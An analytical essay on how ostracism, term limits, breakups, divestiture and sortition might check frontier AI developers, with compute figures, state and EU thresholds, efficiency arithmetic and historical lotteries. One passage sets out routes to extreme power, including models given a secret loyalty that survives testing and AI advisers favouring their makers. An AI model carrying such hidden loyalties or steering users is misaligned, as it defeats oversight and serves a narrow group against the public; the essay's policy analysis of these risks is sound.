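# Ostracism, Term Limits, Breakups, Divestiture and Sortition as Checks on Frontier AI

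## Five ways to limit power, and the power that AI developers hold

Societies have limited people, offices and companies with too much power in different ways. Ostracism removes a person, term limits restrict time in office, breakups reduce a company's size, mandated divestiture takes away ownership of an asset, and sortition takes away control over who makes the decisions. The companies that train the most advanced artificial intelligence have grown so large, so quickly, that anyone who wants to limit them must now also choose what to take away.

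### What each institution takes away

Ostracism allowed the citizens of classical Athens to vote, at most once a year, to send one man away for ten years. Nobody had to charge him with an offence, and he kept his property. A term limit fixes in advance the date on which a power ends, so the holder leaves whether or not anyone has a complaint. US presidents are limited to two terms, and a company's charter or licence can also expire on a fixed date.

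A breakup reduces a company's size by splitting it into several independent companies. A court can order one under competition law, the law against monopolies and the abuse of market power, as US courts did with Standard Oil in 1911. Mandated divestiture forces an owner to sell a specific business, asset or shareholding, which then continues under a new owner. In 2024, for instance, the US Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of its video app TikTok or lose the American market.

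Breakups and mandated divestitures overlap, because a court carries out a breakup by making the company divest parts of itself, either to new owners or to its existing shareholders as separate firms. They differ in their trigger, the event or test that sets a check in motion. A breakup splits one company after a finding under competition law. A mandated divestiture concerns a particular asset or stake. It is triggered by a statute, a regulator's condition on a merger, or a security order, and can apply even if the owner has done nothing wrong.

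Sortition means choosing office-holders or decision-makers by lot. It removes control over who decides, since nobody can campaign for, buy or inherit a seat that a lottery fills. Its best-known modern form is the citizens' assembly, in which organisers draw residents by lot, balance the group to resemble the population, and ask it to hear evidence and make recommendations. Unlike the other four methods, sortition takes nothing directly from a powerful company, but it can change who gets to use those methods.

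### Weights, copying and compute

An AI model is hard to take away from anyone. It consists of weights, a long list of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. The developer stores these weights as a file. Anyone with that file and enough suitable chips can run the model, and copying the file leaves the original intact. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called "open-weight", and nobody can recall the copies after that.

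When a court breaks up an oil company, it divides the refineries among the successors. If a court split an AI company in two, both successors could have the complete model. An owner forced to sell a model's weights could secretly keep a copy, and the buyer could not detect this by inspecting the file. Removing a chief executive does not make the model any less capable.

Compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models, is much more like a refinery. Chips sit in buildings and draw a great deal of electricity, and while one company is using a chip, another can't. The research group Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, so that it can add up different makes. A million H100 equivalents would let a developer carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time, according to Epoch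 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Developers also need chips after training to run the finished model for users, a process called inference. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research, including training. So someone who steals the weights and owns a few chips can run the model, but lacks the compute to run it as a workforce of millions.

### Who the frontier developers are

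A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Five appear in most accounts of late 2026: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (the AI division of Facebook's parent company) and SpaceXAI (the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimated how much compute each was using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Who owns the chips |
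|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Mostly cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Mostly cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly SpaceX |

The five developers rank differently by model quality than by compute. Anthropic is third in the table, but its Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November. The five also compete with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which publish capable open-weight models. In early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months, by the measure in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of June.

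### The kinds of power they hold

Money is the easiest part of a developer's power to measure. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's securities filing that its revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, about twelve times the figure of a year earlier but still well under a tenth of one per cent of world output. Its access to capital is much larger. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and in November it sold $81.3 billion of shares in the largest stock market flotation in history. The company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on the first day of trading, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute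 and infrastructure. Those commitments are a burden, but they also give many suppliers a reason to oppose anything that would shrink the company.

Much of the money goes into compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that same third quarter, more than half its revenue. The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates that the world had 16 million in operation at the time, or 12 million if new chips take longer to install. On those numbers, the five developers used roughly two fifths to half of all AI compute. Epoch AI thinks they probably used less than half.

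AI developers don't always own the chips they use, which matters for any plan to break up a company or force a sale. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre, and part of another, from its rival SpaceXAI for up to $15 billion a year. A court would find few chips to divide at either company, but a government that wanted to slow them down would only have to approach the few companies that rent chips to them. Most of the world's AI chips are also within reach of the US government. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

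Companies already use some models without releasing them to the public, as Rose Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The lead these models give a developer is hard to measure from outside. The four-month gap between open-weight and closed models covers only models that outsiders can test, so it may understate how far ahead a developer is.

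Unreleased models are only part of what AI developers know and outsiders don't. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed how its computing capacity has grown, in units of electrical power. Even specialists can only place Google DeepMind's capacity between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents. A regulator with legal powers could demand better numbers, but it would have to know what to ask for, and the company would still know more about what its models can do.

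Political influence is the least clear of the five. Part of it is ordinary lobbying, and part comes from governments' dependence on developers. Stead and Hobbs argue in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that a developer whose systems a government relies on can bargain over terms and resist regulation. They treat a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as an early warning of the risks of concentrated power. Governments can also put pressure on companies.

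### Why AI might concentrate power further than before

Railway and oil companies also became too powerful, and societies more or less dealt with them. The argument that AI could be worse depends on a claim about cooperation.

Stead and Hobbs, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist. Until now that ability has depended on other people. A head of state needs generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might refuse an order or organise a coup. The head of a company needs a board and executives. Large undertakings need far more people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Hadshar argues that the leader of such an undertaking has to persuade all these people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. If AI systems can do the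 work, the leader no longer has to. Access to the best systems will be uneven, so those who control them will gain the most power. Access could become very uneven if one developer automates AI research and each generation of models speeds up work on the next.

The 80,000 Hours profile sets out three routes from there to extreme political power:

- Somebody uses AI to seize an existing institution. A military that replaces soldiers with machines might train them to obey one official instead of the law. A developer's insiders might give models a secret loyalty that survives testing and passes into later generations, or an attacker might hack many military systems at once.
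- Wealth does the work instead. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who produce things and pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would weaken, even if elections went on as before.
- People lose the ability to see what is happening and organise against it, because developers work in secret, events move too fast, or the AI advisers that everyone consults favour the companies that built them.

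Hadshar worries most about the three in combination, but admits that much of this is speculative. A big lead in AI falls far short of control of a state. Stead and Hobbs also call a concentration of power extreme only if it severely disempowers most people and becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Several things could stop the process early. AI might level off in the abilities that matter most, or automated research might speed things up only a little. Voters, courts and the press will fight to keep their power. People plotting to seize power might not trust their own AI systems to stay on their side. Of the possible obstacles, competition has the best current evidence. Rivals follow within months, and Nolan reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third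 quarters of 2026. But the leaders are pulling away from the rest of the industry in compute. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI supposed that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and that their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples. Within five years they would be using about 80% of the world total.

So the situation in 2026 is far from the extreme outcome. The part of the argument about cooperation seems stronger than the rest because it doesn't require a single winner. Five rival companies, or several governments, could all come to need fewer people at the same time.

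It also matters for the five institutions, all of which have relied on people's cooperation. An ostracised Athenian left because his fellow citizens would have made him leave. A company that loses a breakup case splits because its managers, staff and bankers obey the court's order. An actor that needs fewer people has fewer people who can make it comply, which is a reason to agree on a check before anyone needs it. The enforcer also needs oversight. Hadshar warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. One argument for leaving power concentrated is that a developer without rivals would have less reason to cut corners on safety.

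### Four questions for any transfer

Whether one of these institutions could work on an AI developer depends on the answers to four questions.

- What exactly does it remove? Dismissing a chief executive leaves the weights, the compute and the staff in place. Selling a data centre removes compute that the developer may be able to rent back the next day.
- Who enforces it? A court, a legislature, a regulator, a board of directors and a cloud company have different powers and different reasons to hesitate, and some of them depend on the developer they would be acting against.
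- Can the actor refuse or evade it? A developer might keep a copy of the weights, move its training abroad, or put a loyal successor in the empty chair. It might also simply outgrow the order while the lawyers argue: OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.
- What useful work is lost? The chips that give OpenAI its power also serve around a billion users, and a measure that scatters a company's researchers scatters the ones who work on safety too.

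## Deciding that an actor is too powerful, and acting in time

Before any of the five institutions can work, someone has to decide that a person or company has too much power. Societies have used four main triggers for that decision: an annual vote, a fixed date, a size threshold in a statute, and a court finding of wrongdoing. Any of them can restrain a harmless actor or miss a dangerous one, and the choice of trigger largely determines which mistake is more common. Speed also matters, because the slowest trigger takes years and AI changes a great deal in that time.

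### Four triggers compared

Of the possible triggers, an annual vote needs the least evidence. Athenian citizens decided each year whether to hold an ostracism, without requiring proof against anyone. A legislature could similarly vote every January on whether to restrain an AI developer. It would never have to wait more than a year, and it could respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the law. But companies could pool their influence against a rival, and a developer with a popular chatbot could campaign through it. Because legislators could restrain a company just for being unpopular, this trigger would tend to err by restraining harmless companies. It would still miss a dangerous company that voters liked, or one whose best model they had never heard of.

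A fixed date requires no evidence about the holder, so opponents don't have to build a case and the holder can't complain of persecution. But the date has no connection to the danger, and the rule doesn't restrain the holder until the date arrives. If a developer with a four-year licence became dangerous after one year, the trigger would come three years late. The rule also removes harmless holders along with dangerous ones. Holders get round fixed dates by having them extended, by installing a loyal successor, or by finishing what they wanted to do before the deadline.

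A size threshold uses a number such as revenue, users or compute as a proxy for power. If the number comes from audited accounts, the regulator can act within months. A lower threshold catches more dangerous companies but also restrains more harmless ones. A company might avoid the threshold by staying just under it, moving revenue to an affiliate or renting compute through another firm. Legislators can close some of these gaps by counting affiliates together, but a poorly chosen measure is harder to fix. A developer that used its best model only for its own research could be very powerful and have no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised money in 2025 at a reported valuation of $32 billion when it had no product for sale.

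Courts demand the most evidence. US law does not forbid monopoly as such, so the government must prove which market a company monopolised and that it gained or kept the monopoly by unlawful conduct. A developer that became overwhelmingly powerful by building better models would not have broken competition law. This trigger protects harmless companies well but misses many dangerous ones. Defendants can also gain from delay, since they usually keep whatever is in dispute until the case ends.

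A threshold could measure capability directly, which is more closely tied to the danger but harder to assess. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. The evaluation group METR examined the company's August 2026 risk report with access to private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. A trigger that depends on the developer's own assessment can easily come late.

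### The thresholds now in law

Three American states and the European Union have size thresholds that apply or might apply to AI developers. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describe the main duties under the state laws.

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires of them |
|---|---|---|
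| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
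| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU, Digital Markets Act (rules in force since 2023) | "Gatekeepers": broadly, companies with €7.5 billion in EU turnover or a €75 billion market value, and a core platform service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | Follow rules of conduct, such as not ranking their own services above rivals' |

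A developer that crosses any of these lines keeps its weights, compute, chief executive and owners. The state laws require developers to disclose information and fine them for withholding it. The fine for a first violation in New York is up to $1 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. An incident report or audit could later give a court or legislature grounds to remove power, but that would require a further step under another law.

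The Digital Markets Act restricts what gatekeepers may do, and it is the only one of the four that can lead to a structural remedy, meaning one that changes who owns what. If a gatekeeper receives at least three non-compliance decisions in eight years, the European Commission can open an investigation that may end in a forced sale. The Commission cannot force a sale because of size alone. Designation is quick by legal standards. A company has two months to report that it has reached the thresholds, the Commission normally has 45 working days to designate it, and the company must comply within six months after that.

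The Act may not cover the companies that matter most here. A gatekeeper must offer a "core platform service" from a fixed list that includes search engines, browsers and operating systems. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, points out that a standalone AI assistant doesn't clearly fit any of the categories, however large it grows. The Act covers an assistant that Google builds into its search engine but may not cover a rival's separate app.

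### What delay does to a remedy

The US government filed its search case against Google in October 2020, and the judge ordered remedies in September 2025, just under 4.9 years later. The case over Google's advertising technology took about 3.6 years from complaint to remedy. Over periods like these, developers learn to get the same capability from much less compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

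*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k* uses three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

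Compounded over the length of the search case, that is a fall of roughly 6,000-fold, and over the ad tech case about 600-fold. A frontier model may take as many as 100,000 chips to train, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). By the end of a case as long as the search one, training a model with the same capability would take about 16 of those chips, running for the same length of time. After a case as long as the ad tech one, it would take about 160.

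The result depends heavily on the yearly rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold, while Ho and colleagues get about ninefold when they track the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Fall in compute over 3.6 years | Fall over 4.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | About 50-fold | About 200-fold |
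| 6× | About 600-fold | About 6,000-fold |
| 9× | About 2,700-fold | About 44,000-fold |

Even this table understates the uncertainty. Across the three LLaMA families, the estimates run from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant for years and is the same at every scale of training. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test the second assumption, and efficiency may improve faster for large training runs than for small ones. The figure of 16 chips is therefore only illustrative. Other companies would also need to learn the better methods, which the leaders may keep secret.

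Even the threefold rate would change what a court's remedy can do. By the time of judgment, many companies might be able to build the model that worried the government when it sued. That could end a monopoly without a court order, but it would make the model much harder to contain. The defendant would also have developed better models by then.

The same arithmetic makes compute thresholds less effective over time. If the compute required falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year, well below California's threshold. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover new developers with the same capability.

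### Whether progress is speeding up

All of these figures extrapolate from past rates, and evidence from late 2026 conflicts on whether progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), which drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*,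 reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant that AI systems were helping scientists design, train and debug their successors.

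These findings could all be true, because they concern two companies and different measures, and AI can help a great deal with research without speeding up the whole process beyond its earlier trend. But a regulator who had to choose one number would have little basis for the choice. If algorithmic progress doubled in pace, the yearly factor would be squared, from six to thirty-six, and the 600-fold fall during the ad tech case would become about 400,000-fold.

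One possible trigger is an automatic alarm for acceleration. Ho and colleagues tested one on simulated data and found that it could usually detect a doubling in pace within two or three months. But it also gave a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration, so they recommend using it only to prompt further investigation. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

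### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for an international halt to frontier AI development. He asks whether major governments could still impose a halt if they later decided they needed one. Under the system he envisions, governments would ban training above a compute limit, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and inspect one another. He lists fifteen developments that could make a halt harder or impossible, and rates how reversible each one is.

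- **Almost impossible to reverse:** continued algorithmic progress; new methods that need far less training compute, or that make models more capable by running them for longer; and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, or the release of one that can operate without people.
- **Difficult:** losing track of existing chips or of chip production, training that is spread across many small sites, failed restrictions on research, society's dependence on AI, and geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China.
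- **Reversible:** tampering with chip monitoring, AI companies' political influence, states' refusal to accept inspections, and a lack of credible enforcement.

His category of catastrophically dangerous models includes those that could substantially help someone build a directly harmful one. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A government could order a developer to delete such a model, but nobody has a reliable way to verify that every copy is gone.

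Barnett's grades are his own judgement, and they apply to a global halt, which is much harder to achieve than limiting one company. The difference matters most for algorithmic progress, because the wide spread of efficient methods would make a halt almost impossible but would also make it harder for one developer to dominate. He classes company influence, the danger most relevant here, as reversible, though he thinks it worsens society's dependence on AI and states' resistance to inspection. A government might recover from letting a company become too influential, but never from the effects of what the company released in the meantime.

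Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a developer trains a model what it will be able to do. He recommends that governments track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, build tools for monitoring data centres, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and pursue diplomacy. He expects these steps to cost relatively little today, and none of them would halt AI development.

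### The case for waiting

ICLE accepts that late intervention can let harm become entrenched, but gives more weight to the risk of intervening too early. A regulator who restricts a market that is still forming has to predict which companies will keep their power, which has been hard so far. ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic fell from about 86% between April 2024 and March 2025 to roughly 65% in January 2026. Meta put its assistant inside WhatsApp, one of the world's largest messaging services, and still had less than 1%. New companies continue to raise money, and chatbots, unlike social networks, don't become much more valuable to each user as more people join. ICLE argues that rules on how companies build AI into their products could therefore weaken the competition that keeps the leaders in check.

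The shift in traffic shares is good evidence that leadership among chatbots can change quickly, but weaker evidence that power is spreading out, since much of the new competition for ChatGPT came from Google's Gemini. Traffic shares also leave out compute and unreleased models, where the largest developers may be furthest ahead.

ICLE and Barnett are mostly concerned with different kinds of rules. ICLE worries about rules that shape products and business models, while Barnett's first steps are mainly about knowing where the chips are and what the models can do. A legislature could require disclosure early, at a low size threshold, without deciding who should win the market. It could raise the threshold later if it proved too low, although small developers would have paid for the paperwork by then.

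Removing power is a harder decision, and ICLE's warning is more persuasive here. A breakup case filed in 2026 that lasted as long as the search case would end in 2031. Rivals are only months behind, so the company might have lost its lead long before then. A faster trigger would avoid that problem, but whoever controlled it would have to decide on less evidence while every large developer tried to influence the result.

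## Choosing who decides by lot

The main attraction of sortition is that nobody knows in advance who will be chosen to decide. This is one defence if every large developer will try to influence the people who decide whether to restrain it. Athens, Venice and Florence each relied on sortition for a century or more, and each found that a fair draw was not enough by itself.

### Athens

Aristotle considered it democratic to fill offices by lot and oligarchic to fill them by election, in the *Politics* as quoted by the online journal La Vie des idées. Elections favour people who are already rich or well known. In the fourth century BC, Athens drew lots for nearly all its routine administrative posts and elected only its military officers, a few financial officials and the superintendent of springs, as Aristotle records in the *Athenian Constitution*.

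The Council of 500 prepared the business of the Assembly, where all citizens could vote. Each of the ten tribes supplied fifty councillors, chosen by lot. They served for a year, and nobody could serve more than twice in his life. Each tribe's fifty ran daily affairs for a tenth of the year and chose a new chairman by lot every day, so bribing a chairman bought only one day of influence.

Some people cheated at the draw itself. Athens had once shared out certain offices among the demes, its local districts, but according to Aristotle the demes sold them, so the city moved most of those draws up to the tribes, where the pool was larger. Juries needed even more protection, because litigants knew when their trial was coming and had a lot to lose. By Aristotle's time the procedure worked like this:

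1. About 6,000 men aged thirty or over enrolled as jurors each year. Each had a ticket with his name and one of ten letters on it.
2. On the day of a trial, jurors who wanted to serve dropped their tickets into their tribe's ten chests, one for each letter. A magistrate drew one ticket from each chest. Its owner then hung all the tickets from that chest in the matching column of the allotment machine, a stone slab cut with rows of slots.
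3. The magistrate poured black and white dice into a tube on the slab and released them one at a time. Each die decided for a whole row of tickets. A white die meant that everyone in the row served, and a black one sent them home.
4. Each man in a winning row drew a ball that told him which court to sit in.

Athens even used a lot to choose the man who hung the tickets because, Aristotle explains, a permanent ticket-hanger might have tampered with the result. The jury, usually 201 to 501 men, then voted in secret. Aristotle describes how each juror held two bronze ballots, one pierced and one solid, so that the litigants couldn't see which one he dropped into the urn that counted. A briber therefore couldn't find out beforehand who the jurors would be, or check afterwards how they had voted.

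Athens added much of this after things had gone wrong. Ancient writers named the politician Anytus as the first man to bribe a jury, in about 409 BC. The daily draw came later and made bribery much harder, but it did not spread influence evenly. Pericles dominated the city as a general, whom the citizens elected year after year, and good speakers could sway a jury whoever was on it.

### Venice

Venice combined lotteries with elections to choose its doge, or head of state. The noble families who ran the republic feared that one of them would capture the office and make it hereditary. From 1268 they used a procedure with five rounds of voting.

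| Lottery | Vote that followed | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 30 members of the Great Council, then cut them to 9 | The 9 elect 40 | 7 of 9 |
| Cut the 40 to 12 | The 12 elect 25 | 9 of 12 |
| Cut the 25 to 9 | The 9 elect 45 | 7 of 9 |
| Cut the 45 to 11 | The 11 elect 41 | 9 of 11 |
| None | The 41 elect the doge | 25 of 41 |

Each lottery broke up any alliance that had formed in the previous vote. The votes let electors use their judgement, but required majorities so large that three electors out of nine could block a name. Until the last round, a family willing to pay bribes did not know whom to bribe.

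The system lasted until the republic fell in 1797, and no family ever made the office hereditary. *How to prevent leadership hubris* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) cites a comparison with Genoa, which adopted a partly random system much later and suffered repeated civil wars between its clans while Venice stayed stable. The comparison covers only two cities, and Venice also stripped the doge of so many powers that there was less to fight over. The lottery kept the peace among the nobles but did nothing for other Venetians, who had no place in the Great Council.

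### Florence

In Florence, someone gained control of the lottery while the draws continued in public. From 1328 the city filled its chief executive body, the Signoria, by drawing names from bags every two months. A committee first voted in secret on each candidate, and officials called *accoppiatori* put the names of those who passed into the bags. The short terms and unpredictable winners were meant to prevent any family from holding on to power.

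In 1434 the draw happened to produce a Signoria friendly to the exiled banker Cosimo de' Medici, and it called him home. To avoid depending on luck again, his party used emergency councils it dominated to let the *accoppiatori* put so few names into the bags for the top posts that they could in effect pick the winners. The Medici controlled the city largely this way until Florence expelled them in 1494. A reform a few years later widened the pool from about 200 members of the wealthiest families to roughly 3,200 citizens, according to Berger and colleagues.

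### The odds of a captured panel

Suppose that 40% of citizens support a faction, for example people who will always side with a particular AI company. If organisers draw 101 citizens at random, the chance that the faction gets at least 51 seats is

*P* = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(101 − *k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 101. The answer is about 2%. On a panel of 501, the size of many Athenian juries, it falls to about three in a million.

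| Faction's share of citizens | Chance of a majority on a panel of 101 | On a panel of 501 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 0.0003% |
| 45% | 16% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 84% | 98.8% |

A large panel also makes bribery more expensive. The faction would typically start with 40 seats out of 101 and need to buy 11 more, but on a panel of 501 it would start with about 200 and need 51.

All of this assumes that the people drawn turn up, but modern organisers can rarely compel them. If members of the faction were twice as willing to serve as everyone else, they would make up 57% of the volunteers. They would then win a majority on a panel of 101 about 93% of the time, and on a panel of 501 almost always. A bigger panel makes this worse because it reflects the biased pool more closely.

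EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full figures on who volunteers. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered its questionnaire, and 177 were willing to give up four days. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who answered and 49% of the volunteers, while the share on the political right fell from 11% to 7%. The organisers adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection so that the 40 members would better match the population. This method can correct for education or age, but not for traits nobody thought to balance, such as owning shares in an AI company.

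### The record of modern assemblies

By November 2021 the OECD had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies worldwide, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them. Nearly all were advisory, unlike an Athenian jury, whose verdict was final.

Ireland has the best-known record. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. It recommended same-sex marriage, which 62% of voters approved in a 2015 referendum. The Citizens' Assembly that followed had 99 members and a judge as chair. It spent five weekends on abortion, and 64% of members voted to allow it without restriction as to reasons. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The members were evidently a fair sample of the country on that question. It is harder to say whether they changed the outcome, since public opinion had been moving for years, but they made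 it less risky for politicians to hold a vote that many had avoided.

A later assembly on gender equality led to two referendums in March 2024. Voters rejected both by more than two to one, though the government had not used the assembly's wording. Recruitment for an earlier assembly had also gone wrong. In early 2018 the polling company that found its members discovered that a recruiter had filled seven vacant seats through personal contacts, much as the Athenian demes had abused their draws.

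France's Citizens' Convention on Climate was more ambitious. Organisers used randomly generated telephone numbers to recruit 150 people, who met from October 2019 to June 2020. The government asked them how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. They produced 149 proposals, and President Macron, who had promised to pass on their work "without filter", immediately rejected three. The government said it was acting on about 100, wholly or in part, but the environmental news site Reporterre calculated in March 2021 that only about 10% had survived unchanged and more than half had been rejected. At their last meeting, the members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

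The French government budgeted about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member. Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 cost roughly €2 million and covered five topics in about eighteen months. Both sums are small compared with a frontier developer's revenue. Members' time is scarcer than money, since they have jobs and families and most can only meet at weekends.

In both countries, the lottery decided who the members were and little else. Politicians chose the questions. Organisers chose most of the experts, which matters more when members know less about the subject. Members also went home between sessions over a period of months, and lobbyists, journalists and relatives could reach them there. Athens limited this risk by choosing jurors on the morning of the trial, but jurors who hear a case for one day cannot learn much about it.

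### Whether luck makes leaders humbler

A lottery might also change how people behave once they have power. Berger and colleagues tested this on 864 students in Zurich, who took a general-knowledge quiz in groups of six. In a third of the groups the highest scorer became leader, in a third the leader was drawn at random, and in the rest the leader was drawn at random from the top three scorers. The University of Basel used a similar mixture of merit and lottery from 1718, to stop powerful families from placing their relatives in professorships.

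The leader then divided real money with the other five. The most even choice gave each of the six 210 units, and the greediest gave the leader 370 and the others 10 each. Participants also estimated how many quiz questions they had answered correctly, which identified those who overrated themselves. Among leaders who did, an estimated 42.3% made a selfish choice after winning the competition, 32.4% after a pure lottery, and 10.2% after the mixture.

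The result is based on few people. Overconfident leaders chose selfishly in 11 of 28 cases after competition, 6 of 17 after the lottery and 3 of 25 after the mixture. Among all leaders, the methods hardly differed. The paper's regression implies 15 selfish choices out of 48 after competition, 14 after the lottery and 13 after the mixture. So the mixture seems to have restrained overconfident leaders, while the other leaders it produced were, if anything, more selfish. The mixture also selected somewhat less competent leaders. Those drawn from the top three had answered about 3.5 more questions correctly than their followers, compared with almost seven more for leaders who won outright. The experiment offers modest support for drawing officials from a qualified shortlist, but little evidence about chief executives with billions at stake.

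### Assemblies on AI that have met

The assembly with the clearest claim to have changed the law met online in Taiwan on 23 March 2024 to discuss false information and deepfakes on large platforms. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, says that the government texted 200,000 random numbers and chose a representative group of 447 people. They talked in groups of ten, with AI only facilitating, and an idea advanced only if its author persuaded the other nine. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the questions, including whether platforms should regulate themselves or face more government supervision.

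Parliament passed a law on digital signatures that May and one against fraud in July. Tang says that scam advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94% within twelve months of the fraud law taking effect. Tang also says that over 85% of the members were happy with the final package and the rest could live with it.

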